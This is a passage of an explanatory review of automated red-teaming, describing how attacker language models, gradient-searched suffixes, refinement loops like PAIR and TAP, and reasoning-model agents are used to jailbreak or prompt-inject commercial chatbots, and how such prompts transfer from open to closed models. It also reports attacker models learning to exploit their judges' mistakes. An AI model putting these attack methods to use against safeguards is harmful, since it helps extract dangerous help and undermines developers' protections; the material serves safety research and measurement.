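# Automated attacker models against commercial language models: transfer of harmful prompts, misuse risk and precautions

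## What does it mean to attack one language model with another?

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Companies also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. People have long tried to get around that training with prompts they write by hand. In an automated attack, a second language model writes the prompts and can produce hundreds of thousands of them.

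Developers use language models to attack their own products as part of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults before others exploit them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, in which people write the prompts, from automated red teaming, in which models or templates generate them. Developers can also combine the two by having people write a first set of prompts and a model generate more from it. The method doesn't depend on who runs it, so an outsider who wants the harmful output itself could use the same tools.

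### How a model learns to refuse

A commercial model gets most of its knowledge from a first, very long round of training on text, and learns to refuse requests later. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI teaches refusal. In a supervised stage, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. To make the examples, developers give an existing model a request and the written safety policy for that kind of request, record its reasoning and answer, and discard the unsafe answers. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model on what is left, so that it applies the policy without reading it each time. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model answers many requests, a scoring model grades each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

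Before GPT-5, OpenAI scored a model on whether it had correctly complied or refused. This approach relies heavily on the user's apparent intent, and wording can hide the real intent. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to $r = h \times s$, where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures how well the answer follows the policy, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer now scores zero however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still score well. In OpenAI's tests, this change made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

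The model learns to refuse from a limited set of examples, which probably explains much of why refusal fails on unusual inputs. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues that identifies two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards both helpfulness and safety, and some prompts favour helpfulness strongly enough to outweigh safety. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns safety from a much smaller range of text than it learns language from, so it can process requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.

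There is some evidence that refusal is a narrow skill. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared replies to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary instructions. In one open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, half of the replies to harmful instructions began with the same few words, while the most common opening among ordinary replies appeared in around 1% of them. In a separate test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. However, the study focused mainly on how refusals disappear after further training and did not test unusual prompts.

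Whether an attack succeeds also depends on chance, because models usually draw each next word at random from a weighted list, so one prompt can produce many different replies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, a hundred times each. For half of the requests, a fairly strict automated check counted at least one of the hundred replies as harmful. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of safety, though the figure is a poor guide to current commercial models because some of the replies were incoherent and Llama 2 is small and old.

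### Attacker, target and judge

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) described a three-part scheme that later work still uses. An attacker model (their "red LM") writes a prompt $x$, and the target model produces a reply $y$. A judge then uses both to label the reply harmful or harmless. The judge can be a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a few lines of code that look for, say, a social security number.

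In one of their examples, the attacker model asked a chatbot what advice it would give someone who could travel back to the past. The chatbot recommended going with the flow and added, "you're an idiot, because you are asking an AI". The judge, a classifier for offensive language, flags replies like this one so that the developer can fix the fault. The question was polite, and a human tester might never have thought to try it.

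In the simplest version, the attacker model writes many prompts and the developer keeps those that the judge flags. More elaborate versions use the judge's verdicts to train the attacker model or to let it revise a prompt that failed. The judge that guides this search can differ from the one that scores the final result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its definitions. A company can also use a similar classifier after release as an output filter, which checks each reply and blocks those that score as harmful.

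### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, and controls the model's input directly. In a prompt injection, the model is working for somebody else, and the attacker hides instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task.

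In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. The recruiter's instructions and the CV reach the model as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

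*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal, defeating safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding trusted instructions. An injection can therefore trigger a normal action, such as approving a candidate in a recruiting tool, where the only problem is the source of the instruction.

Much of the strongest evidence from 2026 concerns prompt injection. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model that it trained with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, all of which were prompt injections, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

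The 84% is for prompt injection and shouldn't be read as the rate at which an attacker model could get dangerous instructions out of GPT-5.1. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that developers defend against injection by teaching the model to rank its sources of instruction and obey the higher-ranking one. Against jailbreaks, developers teach it to refuse or to give a safe partial answer. Success is also measured differently. A program can often check whether an injection worked, for instance whether a secret number leaked, but for jailbreaks Wallace and colleagues had to grade how close a reply came to a maximally harmful answer. They did train GPT-Red on some jailbreaks, but the headline results are about injection.

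OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. That is a large improvement, but it is little evidence of how GPT-5.6 handles harmful requests.

### What an attacker can see

An open-weight model, such as one of the Llama models, has parameters that anyone can download and inspect. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A closed model, such as GPT-5.6, runs on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service.

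An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate how a small change to a prompt would raise or lower the probability of a particular reply. Researchers call this white-box access, and those calculations (gradients) can guide a search directly. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) uses "grey-box" for partial access, where a closed service reveals some numbers but not the parameters. These numbers are usually token probabilities. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An attacker can use these probabilities to tell which of two failed prompts came closer to working.

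An attacker with black-box access receives only the target's text, so two refusals may look identical even if the target came close to complying in one of them. Attackers on closed models often have only this access. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red somewhat more, allowing it a limited number of queries to its target and often showing it token probabilities as well.

An attacker therefore has good reason to work on an open-weight model first and carry the result over to a closed one. The model used for practice is the surrogate model. Two different things can carry over:

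- **Prompt transfer** is the success of a fixed prompt, found on one model, against a different model.
- **Attacker transfer** is the success of an attacker model, trained against one target, at writing new prompts against a different target.

An attacker model could write effective new prompts for a new target even if none of its old prompts worked there, so evidence about one kind of transfer is not conclusive evidence about the other.

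### How to read an attack success rate

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. A common variant, ASR@10, gives each test case ten attempts and reports the share of cases in which at least one succeeds. For $n$ test cases and $K$ attempts at each,

$$\text{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\right]$$

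Here $q_i$ is the harmful request in case $i$, $y_{it}$ is the target's reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful. The bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

More attempts raise this figure even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, ten attempts give about 10%, and 392 attempts give 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which a published study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but allowed its own method 392 replies per request and the rival only one. Wallace and colleagues use both conventions in a single paper, so readers have to check which one each figure uses.

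The judge can matter even more. In a made-up example, a developer trains a chatbot never to insult its users, then tests it with five requests for an insult, ten attempts each. Two judges score the same fifty replies. The lenient one counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, while the strict one counts only replies that insult the user.

| Request | Successes, lenient judge | Successes, strict judge |
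|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **ASR** | **40%** | **6%** |
| **ASR@10** | **80%** | **40%** |

The chatbot's behaviour is the same throughout, yet its failure rate is 6%, 40% or 80% depending on the judge and the counting rule.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% under one that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 replies selected from one target model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found a similar pattern for attacks that run over several turns. When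 three judges had to agree, success rates fell most for the methods whose original judges had been permissive.

Better judges exist, but they still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels. On one dataset, the best judge counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. On a harder dataset, which left out plain refusals, humans agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that one widely used judge reported.

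Such errors can also make two equally safe models look different. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one model, it reports 60%. If the corresponding figures on the other model are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%. A difference of that size between two products, or between an open surrogate and a closed target, could come entirely from the judge.

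### The worry, and what it depends on

Perez and colleagues built their attacker model to help developers, but they also warned that adversaries could use language models to attack commercial ones "in a large-scale, automated way". They compared the advantages outsiders would have with those of a company's own testers. Whether the warning holds depends on three questions, and some of the answers may support it while others don't.

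- **Transfer.** Do attacks that someone develops on an open-weight model work on a closed commercial one? An outsider can also attack the closed model directly, but its owner can limit the number of queries. A surrogate on the outsider's own computer has no such limit.
- **Scale.** Can an attacker model keep producing prompts that are both effective and different from one another? A million versions of one trick may be worth little more than the first, and somebody still has to pick out the replies that are really harmful.
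- **Precautions.** What can a company do before and after release? It can run the same attacks first and train on the results, and it can surround the model with output filters, query limits and monitoring. An attacker who gets past the model's own training may still have to get past these.

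## How do attacker models find prompts that work?

A commercial model refuses most harmful requests, so an attacker model has to find the exceptions. Researchers have developed several methods, which need very different kinds of access. Most share the weakness that the attacker's prompts tend to become more alike as it succeeds more often.

### Four ways to generate questions

Perez and colleagues looked for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot ran on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot's only guidance on how to behave was a hand-written introduction at the start of each conversation, so it was probably an easier target than today's commercial models. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The researchers trained a smaller Gopher model to recognise offensive replies and used it as the judge.

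Let $p_r(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes question $x$, and $p_t(y \mid x)$ the probability that the target replies with $y$. The score $r(x,y)$ is the judge's estimate of how likely the reply is to be offensive. Perez and colleagues tried four ways to get an attacker whose questions draw high-scoring replies.

In zero-shot generation, the attacker, Gopher, sees no examples. The researchers had it continue a list of questions that one person might ask another, and they sampled until they had half a million different ones. In few-shot generation, they put some of these questions into Gopher's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and Gopher wrote similar questions. Neither method changes the attacker's parameters. Supervised learning changes them by training the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies, which makes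 similar questions more probable.

The fourth method is reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the attacker's reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected score, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, averaged over the attacker's questions and the target's replies. Perez and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from, $p_0$, which in their case was the supervised attacker. In a slightly simplified form, the objective is

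$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r,\; y \sim p_t(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_r \,\|\, p_0\right)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the attacker still writes exactly as it did at the start, and it grows as the attacker more often writes questions that the starting model would rarely have written. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly training penalises this divergence.

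Of the half a million zero-shot questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The other methods drew offensive replies more often, but their questions were more repetitive. The table gives two measures of repetition. Self-BLEU rises as questions share more wording, and the last column shows the proportion of all three-word sequences that were unique.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
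|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The human questions came from an earlier project that paid people to provoke chatbots. The reinforcement-learning attacker with the strong penalty roughly matched them on both success and variety. It also found some faults that the people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. The attacker did not have to be as large as its target. A version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of the target's size, drew offensive replies to 4.3% of its zero-shot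 questions.

A developer can use the same scheme to find other faults by changing the attacker's instructions and the judge. Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained a phone number, including some real personal numbers. They also found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of the training text. The judge in these tests was a simple program that searched for a pattern, so its results were much less open to doubt.

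### Why success costs variety

The attacker with the weakest penalty succeeded more than ten times as often as zero-shot generation, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible, and the attacker learned to keep generating such questions. A developer who reads thousands of these successes learns mostly about one fault in the chatbot.

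The objective explains this result. Expected reward is an average, and the surest way to raise an average is to replace weaker questions with the strongest one. Without the penalty, an attacker could do no better than to write its single best question every time. With the penalty, the ideal attacker is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the replies to question $x$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every question keeps some of its original probability, but the high-scoring ones gain exponentially, and they gain more as $\lambda$ shrinks.

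Suppose 1% of the starting model's questions are of a kind that works 60% of the time, and the rest work 3% of the time. Its overall success rate is then 3.6%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal attacker asks the effective kind about 3% of the time and succeeds about 5% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it asks that kind 75% of the time and succeeds 46% of the time. Most of the gain comes from asking the effective kind of question more often. Real training doesn't reach the ideal exactly, but in the results from Perez and colleagues, each cut in the penalty also brought more success and less variety.

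This isn't a quirk of one old chatbot. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, and regularly trained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava measured variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. If $d_b$ is the average distance between the attacks written for the same harmful request $b$, the share of variety that survives training is

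$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}$$

In three runs this ratio ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attacker lost almost 40% of its variety. Over the same period, its first-attempt success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so an experimenter who stopped early would have missed the decline.

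An attacker's prompts seem to narrow later when the target is also learning. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained another attacker against a target that never changed, and that attacker narrowed sooner. After twelve updates it kept 50% of its original variety, compared with 89% for an attacker whose target was learning too. This makes it less likely that the narrowing happens because the target learns to refuse more attacks and leaves fewer kinds that work.

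Tava thinks the reward is the more likely source. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than unsuccessful ones, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. Rewarding only success would amplify that advantage. This explanation fits the mathematics above, but the evidence is thin because each condition was run only once and no experiment changed the reward itself.

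### Learning the judge's mistakes

A second problem with reinforcement learning is that the reward depends on the judge's score, not on actual harm. Suppose one kind of question draws offensive replies half the time, while another draws harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags 90% of the time. The second kind earns almost twice the reward on average, so training will push the attacker toward it. The reported success rate then rises even though the attacker finds fewer real faults.

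The "invisible" questions may be a partial example. Perez and colleagues found that the chatbot's replies were often judged offensive when they contained certain phrases, including "invisibility". In one reply they print, the chatbot picks invisibility as its superpower because it would be useful for spying on people. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is offensive. If the judge is wrong about such replies, an attacker that produces thousands of them repeats the error thousands of times.

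Judges also miss some harms, and this is harder to notice. If the judge never flags a type of harm, the attacker gets no reward for finding it, so training steers it toward other harms. A hate speech classifier, for example, won't lead an attacker to misinformation. Perez and colleagues recommend that developers treat a flawed judge's output as a list of candidates for people or other classifiers to check. That is practical for a varied list of 18,444 cases, but it can't reveal faults that a trained attacker has learned not to elicit.

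### Searching with gradients

An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to guide the search. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) leave the harmful request unchanged and add text to it. An optimisation procedure chooses the added text token by token, without an attacker model.

The procedure needs a goal that it can calculate. Harm is hard to calculate, but the probability that the target will begin its reply by agreeing to the request follows directly from its token probabilities. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the added text and $y^*$ an agreeing opening, the search looks for the $s$ that minimises

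$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p_t\left(y^* \mid x, s\right)$$

How well this works depends on how often a model that has started to agree goes on to comply. Zou and colleagues found that models often do.

Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ is difficult with text because an attacker can only swap one token for another, whereas an attacker on an image classifier can change each pixel slightly. There are also far too many combinations of tokens to try them all. Zou and colleagues use gradients to shortlist swaps. For each position in the added text, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would lower $\mathcal{L}$. Gradients are only accurate for tiny changes, and a swap is a larger one, so the procedure runs the model on a sample of promising swaps, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, and repeats. To find text that works more widely, it minimises the total loss over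 several requests and several models.

Against Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot from 2023, the method produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests. But it can't run directly on a closed model, so an outsider needs a surrogate. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method takes about 256,000 queries and nearly two hours on a data-centre chip for each request. The resulting prompt is usually gibberish that no ordinary user would type, so developers learn little from it about everyday failures. The search also aims only at the first words of the reply, so a target can open by agreeing and then give a useless answer.

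### Revising prompts that failed

Chao and colleagues designed PAIR, a method that needs only black-box access to the target model. Its attacker is an ordinary language model with no extra training. If the judge scores an attempt as a failure, the attacker gets the prompt, the reply and the score back, explains what might improve the prompt, and writes a new one. The target receives each prompt with no record of the earlier attempts.

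PAIR needs dozens of queries, while gradient search needs hundreds of thousands. Against Vicuna, it found a working prompt in about half a minute for about three US cents, and the prompts were readable English. It succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, 73% to Google's Gemini Pro and 48% to GPT-4, but only 4% to Llama 2, 3% to one early Claude model and 0% to another. All of these models are now old, but the differences in success rate show that how a developer trained a model mattered more than whether it was open or closed.

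Revising prompts may contribute less to PAIR's success than its design suggests. Chao and colleagues found that a conversation was most likely to succeed on its first or second prompt, with diminishing returns after that. In very long conversations, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Much of PAIR's success probably comes from starting many separate conversations.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned this line of attempts into a tree. In its method, TAP, the attacker writes several variations of each prompt instead of one. A second model, the evaluator, discards the variations that no longer ask for the original information. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the replies, and only the prompts with the best scores go on to the next round.

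Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each part in turn to see what it contributed. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they allowed this version more queries. Without the check for relevance, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. They explain that discarding irrelevant prompts helps because only a limited number of prompts survive each round, and irrelevant ones can push out all the relevant ones.

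Both methods depend heavily on the judge. TAP stops as soon as its judge, GPT-4, gives a reply the top score, so each additional query adds a chance that a false alarm will end the search. When Chao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human labels on 100 examples, it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies. Its errors on plain refusals must be much rarer, because TAP sent Llama 2 an average of 66 queries per request and GPT-4 still counted only 4% of requests as successes. The false alarms are more likely to come from replies that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful.

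For their main results, Chao and colleagues chose a different judge that raised fewer false alarms (7%) but missed 47% of the real successes. Such choices can greatly change the measured success rate. Mehrotra and colleagues report that gradient search succeeds on 54% of requests to Llama 2, a figure they took from Chao and colleagues. The revised paper by Chao and colleagues, which uses other requests and the more cautious judge, reports 2%.

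Refinement loops suit outsiders well because they require only the access any customer has. Their main weakness is that the attacker's parameters never change, so it learns nothing from one request that it can use on the next. The attacker's own safety training may also get in the way. GPT-3.5 performed worst of the three attackers Chao and colleagues tried, behind two smaller open models, and they suspect its training against harmful content was part of the reason.

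### Rewarding variety

Rewarding an attacker only for success can make its attacks repetitive, so an obvious remedy is to reward variety as well. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, does this by splitting the task in two. First, a language model lists many different goals, each with a question that a judge can use to check whether a reply meets it. The goals only have to be varied at this stage, and asking for these things directly almost never works. The researchers then train an attacker to turn each goal into a prompt that does work.

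The attacker makes several attempts at a goal in a row and can see its earlier ones. Its reward is a product of four terms:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ rewards the first attempt for staying close to a sample request for the goal. $R_{\text{diversity}}$ applies to later attempts and falls as a new attempt becomes more similar to its closest match among the earlier ones. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalises long prompts, because the researchers found that an attacker could otherwise appear more varied just by adding arbitrary text. They multiplied the terms so that the attacker could not score well by ignoring one of them.

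They also refined the measure of difference. Two prompts about different crimes have different embeddings even if they use exactly the same trick. For one version of the attacker, Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compared what remained, which they call style. They tested the attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, with these results for unsafe replies:

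| Method | Success rate | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with an example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier diversity method ("curiosity") | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

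The first two rows show an extreme form of the trade-off that Perez and colleagues described. The last three show that a better reward can greatly reduce it, although each gain in stylistic variety still lowered success somewhat.

The success rates count any reply that a general classifier considers unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues checked instead whether the reply met the specific goal, the attacker that made one attempt at a time succeeded in 15% of cases and the two that made repeated attempts succeeded in 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to get some unsafe reply from GPT-4 Turbo rather than the intended one. This matters less for red teaming, because a developer can use any failure, but someone who wants one particular piece of harmful help would find such an attacker much less useful than you would expect from the 79% success rate.

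Results also varied considerably between training runs and were sensitive to the details of the reward. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may get credit for finding weaknesses in the judge rather than the target, which they regard as an open problem.

Variety is about as hard to judge as harm. Attacks from the "curiosity" method scored four times as high on variety as those from the plain success reward, but Beutel and colleagues thought they looked fairly uniform. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports a similar problem in prompt injection, where attackers satisfied their diversity rewards by rewording a few basic strategies. Its remedy is to keep a running record of the strategies the attacker has already found and give extra reward for attacks that the record doesn't cover.

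*CoFiBreak* (2026) applies a related idea to jailbreaks that run over several turns. It rewards the attacker for covering more strategies and for varying the content within each strategy in ways unrelated to the harmful request. The attacker reached an ASR@10 of 98.8% on a standard set of requests. Against leading models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method. However, the strategies come from a fixed list, so the attacker gets no extra reward for finding a new kind of attack.

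Training an attacker model requires a very large number of replies from the target, but no access to its parameters. Each of Tava's runs used 36,864 training attacks. A developer can easily run that many on its own model, but an outsider could reach a commercial service's query limits long before that and might have to train on a surrogate model instead.

### Reasoning models that simply receive instructions

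By 2025 some general-purpose models could attack others without being trained to do so. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave written instructions to four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Without further human involvement, each model held ten-turn conversations with nine target models and tried to obtain harmful information on 70 topics. Unlike the target in PAIR, these targets received the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin harmlessly and work up to its request. That may matter, because Perez and colleagues had found that their chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as a hostile conversation went on.

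Three language models graded every reply for harm from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The headline attack success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests, 68 of 70, that drew the maximum score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. Each request was tried in 36 pairings of ten turns each, and a single top-scoring reply was enough for it to count as a success. The rate therefore does not measure how likely an individual attempt is to succeed or how likely a given attacker is to defeat a given target.

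Other figures in the same paper give a better idea of those chances. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximum-score reply to only 2 of the 70 requests, compared with 43 for GPT-4o and 63 for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained the maximum score from at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. The share of individual replies with the maximum score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for requests about cybercrime. These shares are far below 97%, although they understate how often a serious attempt worked because they include the small talk at the start of each conversation.

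The conversations clearly had an effect. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests to the targets directly, even the weakest target gave a maximum-score reply to only about 4% of them. Part of the difference may come from the extra chances that ten turns and four attackers provide.

This approach requires less of its user than any other. The user needs only access to two chat services and some written instructions, with no training or technical skill, but has little control over what the attacker does. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or became confused about its role and started defending the target. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and refused to continue. The attackers also showed little creativity and mostly used forms of persuasion listed in their instructions. Since they don't learn from one conversation to the next, a target that resists the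 listed approaches may keep resisting them.

### Goals that were absent from training

A trained attacker could in principle combine the strengths of these methods by learning general skills and applying them to any goal its user describes. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to build one at NVIDIA from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that had itself been safety-trained. For each goal, a much larger model generates specific examples, possible ways to disguise the request, and criteria for success. The attacker uses the examples and disguises to write prompts, and a judge applies the criteria to the target's replies to produce the reward. This allows training on goals that have no ready-made classifier.

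On goals from its training, the best version of the attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% before training. On goals it had never seen, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% before training, and another version reached 37.8%. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, so the drop from 85% to 29.35% may partly reflect stricter or less suitable scoring. Comparing the trained and untrained models on the same goals avoids this problem. Training added about 51 percentage points on familiar goals and between 8 and 17 on new ones, so some skill carried over, but most of it was specific to what the attacker had practised.

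On some of the unseen goals, the trained and untrained attackers both scored zero. Padmakumar and colleagues attribute this to the preparation stage, where the larger model had changed the goals so much that the attacker pursued a different goal from the one the judge checked for. The results therefore depend heavily on how well the goal is described, and a person may have to check the description. Performance on some new goals also peaked early in training and then declined, which suggests that the attacker was overfitting to its training goals.

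When the researchers first trained an attacker on a single goal, with a single automatic detector as the reward, it tended to produce simple attacks that exploited the detector. With many goals and separate criteria for each, they found no significant examples of this. The trained attackers' successful prompts were on average only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, and the more successful trained attackers also produced more varied prompts. The trade-off between success and variety therefore depends partly on how narrow the training is. Rewarding variety directly sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but in other runs training collapsed and left a very poor attacker.

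## Do prompts found on open models work on closed commercial ones?

An outsider can develop prompts on an open-weight surrogate and send only the finished ones to a closed model. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer since 2023 and report success rates on closed models from 0% to more than 80%. Some prompts carry over, but how often depends on the method, the target model and how the researchers count successes.

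### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues used their gradient search to find suffixes that go at the end of a harmful request. They searched with 25 requests at once, using two sizes of Vicuna as surrogates, and two separate runs produced two suffixes. For a third suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot, to the surrogates. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests. They counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request, which a person sometimes had to judge.

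| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix in the last row is the other three joined together. The paper's text gives a higher figure for GPT-4, 53.6%, than this table does.

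The same four suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on 2.1% of requests to Claude 2, or about eight out of 388. Adding Guanaco to the surrogate models raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but the resulting suffix did slightly worse on GPT-4. An attacker who could not test on the target would have had no good way to predict these effects.

The PaLM 2 column is not comparable with the others. Zou and colleagues took one reply per prompt from the GPT and Claude models, with randomness turned off. They took eight per prompt from PaLM 2 and counted a success if any was harmful. With four suffixes, a request to PaLM 2 could therefore have up to 32 chances to succeed.

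As the search went on, the success rate on models outside it rose at first and then began to fall, so an attacker with no access to the target could easily stop at the wrong point. But one of the researchers got nearly all the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 to work by spending up to 30 seconds rewording each one.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so the companies had an early chance to train against such suffixes. All five models are also long out of date.

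### Gradient search on later targets

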